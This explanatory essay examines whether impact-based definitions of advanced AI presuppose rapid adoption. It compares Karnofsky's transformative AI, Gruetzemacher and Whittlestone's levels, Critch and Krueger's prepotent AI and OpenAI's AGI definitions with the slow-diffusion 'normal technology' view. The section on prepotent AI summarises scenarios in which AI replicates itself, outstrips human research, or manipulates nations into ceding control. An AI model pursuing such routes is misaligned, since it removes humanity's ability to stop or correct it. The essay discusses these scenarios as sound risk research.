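# Do impact-based definitions of advanced AI assume rapid adoption?

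## What are impact-based definitions, and what is the slow-diffusion view?

An impact-based definition of artificial intelligence classifies a system by its effects on the world rather than by its capabilities or inner workings. The best-known example is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters use the term to predict when large changes will come, and writers on AI risk use it to describe what those changes would endanger. Other writers expect AI to spread slowly. The most prominent are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call their position "AI as normal technology". On the slow-diffusion view, using a term like "transformative AI" attributes to the technology effects that employers, regulators and users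 do much to produce, and may assume the rapid adoption that is in dispute.

Suppose a company releases a system that can do most office work. It drafts contracts, reconciles accounts and answers customers at least as accurately as a clerk, and it costs less than a clerk's wage. Two years later, a few firms have rebuilt departments around it. The rest have bought licences, and their staff use the system for letters and summaries, but job descriptions, approval chains and headcounts have not changed. Has transformative AI arrived?

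Someone who takes the term to require an actual transition will say the milestone has not been reached, because output and employment look much as before. Someone who asks only what the system would do if firms used it fully may say it has, though full use would require years of reorganisation, some changes in the law and many decisions that nobody has taken yet. The two can agree on every fact about the software and the offices and still disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

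### Capability, deployment and diffusion

Discussions of AI "progress" tend to conflate capability, deployment, and diffusion. Capability is what an AI system can do on specified tasks, at a stated cost and reliability. Deployment means making a system available for use. Diffusion is the spread of productive use through an economy or society, including the changes in work and institutions that such use requires.

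The legal profession offers an example of each. A language model that passes the bar exam has a capability, though a narrower one than it sounds. Narayanan points out in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A vendor deploys the model by building it into a legal research tool and offering the tool for sale. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new writing, diffusion comes only when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Diffusion also includes any changes the firms must then make to who does the research, who checks it and how they bill for it.

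The adoption lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when it is used widely enough to have a stated effect. It varies greatly by trade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to be adopted, because regulators must approve them, hospitals must fit them into clinical routine, and physicians must train on them.

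Deployment is easy to mistake for diffusion now that a chatbot company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, came to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. It also reports that GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, raised their use dramatically. So much of the lag came from users having to pick the model from a menu, and one product release removed that obstacle. The example is better evidence that deployment differs from diffusion than that diffusion is slow.

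Disagreements over adoption figures are often about whether a figure measures how many people use AI or how much they use it. Anthropic (2025) reported that the share of US employees using AI at work had doubled in two years, from 20% to 40%, and interpreted this as unprecedented speed. Narayanan's slides give a similar figure, 40% of US adults, alongside an estimate that people used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

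### Why define AI by its effects?

The older term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the term commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Some early definitions required more than performance. A 1997 definition that METR quotes required systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term with Shane Legg in the early 2000s, wanted "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

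Requirements like these invite a long argument about whether a system understands itself or only produces sentences that look like understanding. That question may interest philosophers for its own sake, but a definition based on effects lets funders set it aside if they want to know whether the economy is about to change or a disaster is coming.

Writers also wanted their definitions to include narrow systems. An AI that could speed up drug discovery tenfold but could not plan a holiday would fail most tests of general intelligence, but might still matter more than a system that passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they describe AI as jagged, superhuman in many ways but lacking a toddler's grasp of the world in others, and they expect people to feel its transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike.

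That essay sorts definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. Internals are hard to observe. Behaviour usually means benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making anything useful. These problems make impact appealing, but laboratory tests can't measure it. The essay classes OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, as impact-based because how well a machine does a job depends partly on what people allow it to do.

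Another way to avoid the problems with "AGI" is to stop using the term. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued in 2026 that people who use it to predict a sudden phase change should name the milestone they think will trigger that change and explain why. One of Toner's candidates is fully automated AI research. A milestone like this is a capability, so anyone who thinks it will transform society has to argue for that connection explicitly.

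### The four stages of the normal-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, both of which they call transformative. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species whose own development determines what happens to everyone else. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which they present as a median outcome without attaching probabilities.

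On the slow-diffusion view, AI goes through four stages on its way from the laboratory to society, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides and adds some limits from the essays.

| Stage | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas; computing costs; skills that need real-world data |
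| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably; the "last mile" of fitting it to a task |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people take to learn new tools and habits |
| Structural adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

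The stages feed back into one another. Narayanan argues that models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which they can do only where people have put them to work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan grants that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers coding for each one, but says it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra asks whether better models might carry over skills from fields where data is easy to collect. If they can, the second stage gets much shorter, but we can't tell from the history of older technologies whether they can.

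The last stage is the least predictable. Individual habits change slowly but fairly steadily, whereas reforming an institution requires many parties to act together, and they may fail to. The 2025 guide points to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The guide adds that wide use need not bring wide benefit. In litigation and scientific publishing, rivals who all get the same tool may use the gain to compete harder with each other.

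The slow-diffusion view does not depend on AI research stalling. The authors predict slow impact "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and when the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers, they told those readers that they had misunderstood the argument. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the view, so benchmark results cannot settle whether it is right. Evidence about products, hours of use and reorganised firms could.

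### The electrification of factories

The standard historical example of long lags is the electric motor. The economist Paul David brought it into the debate about computers in 1990, when people were asking why so much computing power had raised productivity so little.

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883. At the turn of the century, steam engines still provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machines. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1%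 a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

What took so long? In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned line shafts that ran under the ceiling of each floor, and belts connected them to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. This saved some energy, but energy was a very small part of production costs.

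The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one section without stopping the others. This required new plants, and David and Wright argue that scrapping serviceable old ones was not profitable before the 1920s. Electricity also had to get cheaper. Its price fell substantially from 1914–17 onwards, after large central stations had replaced generators in individual factories. This depended partly on political changes that freed the utilities from regulation by individual towns.

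Factory records show the same obstacles. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected reports from North Carolina manufacturers for 1905 to 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. Many owners still did not electrify, despite these gains. Factories with water power were slower to switch than those with steam, and Damron attributes this to money already invested in the old equipment. Partnerships and sole owners, who had less access to capital, lagged behind corporations. Being close to a hydropower plant helped adoption, but only within about 30 kilometres.

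Electricity took roughly forty years to go from first use to a productivity surge, but it would be a mistake to apply that number to AI. Some of the delay came from the technology still developing, rather than from slow adoption. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower, and cheap power came a generation later, so if capability means performance at a stated cost, the capability was still arriving. The surge also had other causes. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended, and this gave employers new reasons to reorganise. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found only a weak link between electrification and productivity.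 Adoption could also be quick once conditions were right. The share of North Carolina's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926.

The claim that survives is that a technology can be plainly better, and on sale, and still yield little until its users rebuild their work around it. An electric motor, for example, could not redesign the factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the reply from those who expect AI to spread fast, which is that advanced systems might adapt to the organisations they enter, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job.

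### The view as of November 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the latest statement of the position. Published on 10 November 2026, it announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), whose founders hold four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform. The fourth is that managing the risks of AI takes a broad portfolio of defences. In the founders' view, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is only one part of that portfolio, and the most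 neglected part is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

They also place themselves on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. The top left is what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and also among some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main protection. The bottom right holds people who treat present professions, rules and organisations as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. They place STABL in the top right, high on both axes, where they think few people belong.

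In medicine, for example, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone in the bottom right would reply that clinical trials take years, whatever a machine discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they think we should also ask whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in simulation. In their view, the length of an adoption lag depends partly on people's choices.

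The 2026 statement also gives more room to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that this was not a crux for them, since better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the system. Measuring recursive self-improvement is the first item on STABL's research agenda. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. The result matters more to the slow-diffusion view than its main argument suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself.

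## What do the main impact-based definitions commit their users to?

Impact-based definitions differ in what must be true for a system to qualify. A realised-effect definition applies only once the effect has happened. A conditional-effect definition applies earlier, as soon as deploying the system would produce the effect. Some definitions that appear to be about impact actually describe what a system can do, and mention the economy only to specify the relevant tasks.

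The imaginary office system does not count as "transformative" under a realised-effect definition, but it probably does under a conditional-effect definition. Under a definition based only on whether the system could do a clerk's work, it would have counted on the day of its release.

A definition may also include a deadline. Without one, the term still applies if diffusion is slow and the effect takes eighty years. None of the definitions below has a deadline, although some of the writers who use them think the effect may come quickly.

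### Karnofsky's two definitions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes the kind of AI Open Philanthropy had in mind when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. The organisation judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky started with the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and asked whether AI could match them.

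The post gives a rough definition and a detailed one. Under the rough definition, transformative AI is AI that "precipitates a transition" at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that precipitates no such transition does not qualify, however capable it is, so on a plain reading the definition depends on realised effects. It also presupposes deployment, since a system that nobody uses cannot precipitate a transition. It does not specify how fast the transition must happen, and the agricultural revolution, one of its two benchmarks, took millennia.

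"Precipitate" can also mean "set off", as a spark sets off a fire. On that reading, historians in 2080 might agree that transformative AI arrived in 2030 because AI from that year set off the later changes, although nobody could have been sure of it at the time.

Karnofsky thought the rough definition left a lot to judgement, so he added the detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. One way is for the AI to be able to do everything human scientists would do to develop another technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition on the same scale. This depends partly on what the AI can do and partly on what happens later. Another way is for surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology with AI at its centre to become advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself. Karnofsky says that whether a leap in surveillance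 counted would depend on "the details of how it played out".

The remaining way concerns jobs and wages, and it differs in kind because it requires only a capability at a stated cost. It covers AI systems that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. A system can qualify before anyone has put it to work or lost a job to it. The tasks are fixed as of 2016, so if clerks move on to new kinds of work, the test still uses what clerks did that year.

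Karnofsky notes that neither definition "strictly implies the other", but thinks that anything meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" meet the rough one. The dispute about diffusion is over how likely that is. A system that could do half the world's paid work would immediately pass the detailed definition's jobs-and-wages test, but it would meet the rough definition only after employers had used it on an enormous scale. Karnofsky expects the ability to be enough for a major economic transformation, which the post words as a prediction about adoption. He supports it with a claim about capability, that an AI with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in some fields and so might also qualify in one of the other ways.

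The choice of definition affects how to read the forecast in the same post, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within twenty years. Karnofsky used the detailed definition wherever the forecast needed detail. Part of the evidence was a survey about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Asked for the year by which this had a 10% chance of happening, researchers gave an average answer of 2034 and a median of 2024. Karnofsky had strong reservations about such surveys and relied more on long conversations with technical advisers about the remaining obstacles. Both kinds of evidence are mostly about what machines will be able to do. Anyone who applies the 10% figure to the rough definition is adding a claim about adoption, which needs separate evidence.

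### Impact that is "locked in"

Luke Muehlhauser later wrote a short note for Open Philanthropy because most people who read the rough definition misunderstood it. They had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured a much smaller change than the one the definition describes. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

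The note is about the size of the impact, but one of its footnotes deals with timing. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect an impact on that scale within the next few decades, but it saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" the impact by then. It compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially certain, though most had yet to occur.

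On this reading, AI is transformative once its effect is all but inevitable, even if the effect has not happened yet. Offices could take sixty years to reorganise around the AI of the 2030s, and that AI would still have been transformative in the 2030s. The objection that adoption takes decades therefore does not contradict anyone who uses the term this way.

The reading instead assumes that once developments in AI have locked in an outcome, what employers, legislators and users do afterwards can change its date and details, but not whether it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the development of a technology settles so much. They also expect AI to transform society, so they can agree with Open Philanthropy that the change will be large. But they disagree about what decides the outcome, and they think much of it remains undecided long after a capable model exists. A defender could reply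 that the footnote is only about magnitude, meaning that the six measures will change a great deal but people's choices will determine the direction. That claim is easier to believe, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what the transformation will be like.

The example of 1810 fits the slow-diffusion view better than it first appears to. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) dates the industrial revolution in Britain from the mid-eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth. By 1810 it was more than half over, and British mines and mills had been running steam engines for decades. If anything had made the outcome unavoidable by then, it was a technology already in use, with mines, factories and a workforce built around it. So the example supports the claim that an effect can become unavoidable before most of it arrives, but gives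 little reason to think that invention alone can make it unavoidable. The corresponding moment for AI would come some way into diffusion, well after a laboratory finishes training a model.

Forecasters who predict a locked-in transformation by 2036 will also be unable to score their prediction in 2036, just as nobody in 1810 could have checked whether the future was locked in. By contrast, they could at least try to test a system on the tasks in Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages clause.

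### Two thresholds for one word

By the end of the 2010s, "transformative AI" had several definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four: Karnofsky's; one by Allan Dafoe about AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power"; one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe about long-term impacts that "may be as profound as the industrial revolution"; and one by Michael Horowitz that covered anything between a narrow system and a superintelligence. They found all four ambiguous and turned to economic history to ask what people mean when they say a technology transformed a society.

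They begin with "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Such a change may be small. The QWERTY keyboard layout, patented in 1878, is still in use although many people now think it a poor one. They therefore separate important changes from trivial ones by breadth, or how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity, or how large it is for its time.

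Combining these gives three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life. Radically transformative AI could do this on such a scale that the usual measures of human progress shift as they did in the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Electricity belongs at the middle level. It changed nearly every part of daily life, and trying to do without it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and trade. But it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, and both lines bend sharply at the industrial revolution. They suggest looking for a pervasive rise in productivity as the sign of middle-level change.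 They set no deadline for this rise, so the four-decade lag in American factories does not disqualify electricity.

As a result, the word "transformative" now has two thresholds. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative AI". Narayanan and Kapoor use "transformative" for the lower threshold. Two people can agree that AI will be transformative while one expects something like the spread of electric power and the other expects a break in the history of civilisation.

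Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by the "potential" for change, and they emphasise that word because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of system will do. This makes theirs a conditional-effect definition, but an undemanding one that a great many systems meet, because a system need only be able to transform society under some circumstances, even if it might well not do so when deployed. The two thought that AI capabilities of the time might already be narrowly transformative, because wider use of surveillance software could permanently change policing and the power of states without any technical advance. They also thought that whether surveillance prevented dissent depended more on politics than on technology. Someone who adopts their definition can therefore call a system transformative and still hold that institutions will decide whether any transformation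 happens.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave the speed of change open. They suggest that AI might match the effects of electricity in much less time because it fits into information technology that people already have, but they list this as a question for research. They also point to a difficulty for every definition that attributes a revolution to a technology, because historians do not agree that any single technology ever caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with other features of society. They reply that "AI" may itself name a cluster, which includes language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This reply helps with AI as a whole, but not with deciding whether a particular model is transformative.

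Later definitions differ on whether AI must actually transform society to count as transformative. A post by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, quotes a version from Epoch, which studies trends in AI: transformative AI is AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". Wide deployment is a condition in this definition, so people who use it don't have to predict that it will happen. Convergence Analysis chose as its own definition AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The word "causes" makes this a realised-effect definition. Yet Convergence Analysis also warns in the post that the date when transformative AI is developed is not the date when it transforms society. The definition and the warning are consistent only if people apply the label in retrospect, to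 a system that was developed before it had changed anything.

Convergence Analysis adds that the gap may be short. People have adopted new technologies faster and faster, and an AI agent pursuing its own goals might not wait for anyone to adopt it. Both claims are predictions that may be right, but accepting the definition does not commit anyone to them.

### Prepotent AI and the deployment event

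In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted to discuss threats to human survival without first settling whether machines would reach human-level or general intelligence. They introduced the term "prepotent AI" for a system whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". Their definition of each condition includes the phrase "if deployed".

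The impact condition for prepotent AI requires effects at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger say this condition roughly corresponds to Karnofsky's transformative AI, and they treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI. Read literally, their condition is stricter, because Karnofsky requires a change comparable to only one of those revolutions.

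The other condition is that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed that they should. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "unstoppable" technology. Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it. A technology that spreads because no company or country dares to give it up first is not prepotent, since unanimous agreement would end it. Electricity is not prepotent either, because engineers could shut down the grids if everyone agreed, though doing so would cause terrible harm. Practical irreversibility in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense does include electricity, since it covers changes that could be undone only with great harm or expense. Critch's web page introducing Critch and Krueger's report uses a looser definition of prepotence, which includes AI that is "very difficult" to turn off through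 coordinated effort. Under that definition, a society's dependence on a technology could bring that technology much closer to being prepotent.

Prepotence is a conditional-effect property, so even a system that is never deployed could be prepotent. The definition does not imply that anyone will build or deploy such a system. But describing a particular system as prepotent commits the speaker to a claim about how the world would respond to it, including that no government or coalition could hold it back.

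Critch and Krueger do not separate deployment from diffusion when they define the term, and whether a system would need diffusion to meet the definition depends on which of their example capabilities it has. One is replication. A system might copy itself and consume physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene, as a virus can overwhelm a body without being cleverer than it. Another is technological autonomy, the ability to do research and engineering better than all the world's experts together. A system with that ability might expand across the physical world and leave people as helpless as other animals have been against human industry. Neither route needs customers, so the system would not have to wait for firms to reorganise. The last example is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, "suddenly or gradually". That route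 depends on human decisions and could take many years.

Critch and Krueger define a transformative AI deployment event as one in which either a transformative technology is deployed or a deployed technology becomes transformative. They define a prepotent AI deployment event in the same way. They include the second case because if a system becomes prepotent while in use, humanity may lose control from that point on, just as if the system had been prepotent from the start.

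The second possibility is especially important for slow diffusion because the wording does not require the software to change. A deployed system could become transformative most obviously because its developer improves it or it learns on the job. It might also do so because people invent things that work with it and rebuild their organisations to suit it, as factory owners did when they laid out new plants around the electric motor. The event could then come ten years after the launch, without a new model.

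After a transformative deployment event, Critch and Krueger hold, a highly significant global transformation will occur, though people might still be able to reverse or stop it. This is like Open Philanthropy's "locked in" reading in that the event comes before the effect, but it leaves people more power over what follows. They lose the ability to stop or reverse the change only with a prepotent deployment event, and even then they might channel it. A further event, which need not follow, is the deployment of AI that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans. The three events can coincide or lie years apart, but they cannot come in a different order, because each category sits inside the one before. (Critch and Krueger set aside the case in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every step and never does.)

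### OpenAI's definition of AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term "AGI" for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object to this definition as impact-based, but the wording is ambiguous. "Outperform" might mean that the systems do better than people in a fair comparison, or that they do better in real jobs, with the permissions and responsibilities those jobs involve.

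Two other passages in the charter support the comparison reading. OpenAI expects AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", so broad impact cannot mark the arrival of AGI. It also promises to use any influence it gains over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which makes most sense if AGI can exist before anyone deploys it. On this reading, the charter defines AGI by capability, and economic value only determines which tasks count.

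This definition is looser than Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages clause. It has no condition about cost, so a system that outperformed accountants at a hundred times their salary would qualify. It also has no base year. If machines came to do bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would stop being a large part of economically valuable work, and people would increasingly earn money from work that machines do worse. A definition tied to the economy of the moment could therefore become harder to meet as the systems improve.

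OpenAI's leaders have recently used the term "AGI" in a way that fits the capability reading. The company released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported the announcement alongside the charter's definition. Brockman spoke before the public had the model, when no firm could yet have reorganised itself around Astra, so a claim that Astra is AGI could only be about what it can do.

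Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the term without defining it a few months earlier. He also wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time", which is close to what advocates of slow diffusion believe.

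### A definition with money attached

For several years OpenAI could not leave the meaning of AGI so open, because its contracts with Microsoft depended on it. The partnership began in 2019 with a plan to license some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", so the parties needed a way to tell when the pre-AGI period had ended. Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

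In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

The words "ability to generate" make this a conditional-effect definition, since the systems have to be capable of earning the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarised the same report differently. In its summary, the systems must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also "need to generate" the returns. That would make it a realised-effect definition, and the difference would have been worth a great deal to both companies. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual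 profit until 2029, so a definition that required actual profits could not be met for many years, whatever the models could do.

Even in the conditional version, the profit a system could generate depends on what customers will pay and what rivals charge, as well as on the technology. If a competitor gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's might lose the ability to earn $100 billion without becoming any less capable. Under this definition, two identical systems could therefore differ in whether they count as AGI.

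The later terms moved away from this. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Some important rights still depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and the two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products no longer depended on the definition. It would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not include the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition had not changed.

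Two months later, the companies dropped the trigger. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred from the new wording that the clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone, and in September Brockman confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. With large sums at stake, the two companies had tried a profit figure and then a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates, which require no interpretation.

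### The definitions sorted

The table sorts each definition by its most natural reading, but two placements are debatable. The "locked in" reading belongs with the conditional definitions because the effect has not yet happened, but it commits its users to more than the others do, because they must claim that the effect will happen, not only that it would or could. OpenAI's charter definition belongs with the capability definitions only if "outperform" compares abilities.

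| Definition | What has to be true | Does it presuppose deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| **Realised-effect** | | |
| Karnofsky, rough definition | AI has set off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |
| Karnofsky, detailed definition: science, and technology centred on AI | AI has the required ability, and the technology in question drives such a transition | Yes, for the transition |
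| Convergence Analysis | AI has caused significant, irreversible change across society | Yes |
| **Conditional-effect** | | |
| Open Philanthropy, "locked in" reading | Developments in AI have made such a transition all but certain | Its users predict enough use to bring the transition about |
| Epoch | Wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution | Only as a supposition |
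| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, all three levels | AI could lead to practically irreversible change of the stated breadth and extremity | Only as a supposition |
| Critch and Krueger, prepotent AI | Deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and nobody could stop it | Only as a supposition |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, reported profit threshold | The systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Only as a supposition, though one that includes paying customers |
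| **Capability** | | |
| Karnofsky, detailed definition: jobs and wages | AI could do the tasks behind most jobs or wages of 2016, at a similar cost | No |
| OpenAI, charter | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |

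## What do the normal-technology critics object to?

In May 2025, a month after *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone*. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools as part of its reasoning, and some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor did not find the label crazy, but they thought it hardly mattered. They argue that businesses and governments have no reason to act differently if a company declares that it has built AGI, by whatever definition.

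The normal-technology critics contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. The critics expect AGI to have no clear, observable threshold and no immediate effect on the world.

The essay contains four objections to describing AI systems in terms of their impact. They have different targets, and some would still apply even if AI spread very fast.

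### Effects belong to the world

Narayanan and Kapoor call OpenAI's charter definition of AGI "potentially very useful" to people like themselves who care about AI's effects, since AI that outperformed everyone at most economically valuable work would have large effects. But they object that the definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends at least as much on complementary inventions, and on how far organisations choose to build AI into their work, as on the software. They therefore call it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

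Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running experiments on people. Whether AI can outperform the researcher without human help depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run such experiments on a large scale. They think society should not and will not allow this, so AI cannot perform the function of a medical researcher, however capable it becomes. They admit the case may be extreme but say similar bottlenecks arise in virtually every job.

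The example shows that doing a job takes permission as well as skill. A surgeon who moves to a country where she has no licence cannot work there as a surgeon, but she still has the skill to operate. If "outperform" compares abilities, an AI system could meet OpenAI's definition without a licence to do anything. The objection does succeed against definitions that require AI to be doing the work already.

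The category-error objection is less successful against conditional-effect definitions. Calling a mushroom poisonous is not a category error, even though the harm would occur in somebody's body and only if they ate it. People understand the word because they know roughly which condition it assumes, which is that someone eats an ordinary amount. "Transformative if deployed" has no such standard condition. It doesn't specify which permissions the system would have, how long people would have to adapt to it, or which laws they would change. In the medical case, two people who fill in these details differently will reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Conditional-effect definitions are therefore incomplete until someone states the conditions of deployment.

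### Nobody can tell until afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an AI system transforms anything depends on what people do with it after its release. Anyone who defines AGI by its impact can therefore apply the label only in retrospect.

The critics also claim, more radically, that until AI has spread everywhere, nobody will know whether it could even in theory automate most work, because nobody can build a convincingly messy imitation of real jobs in a laboratory. In May 2025, for example, no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, even though the task looks trivial.

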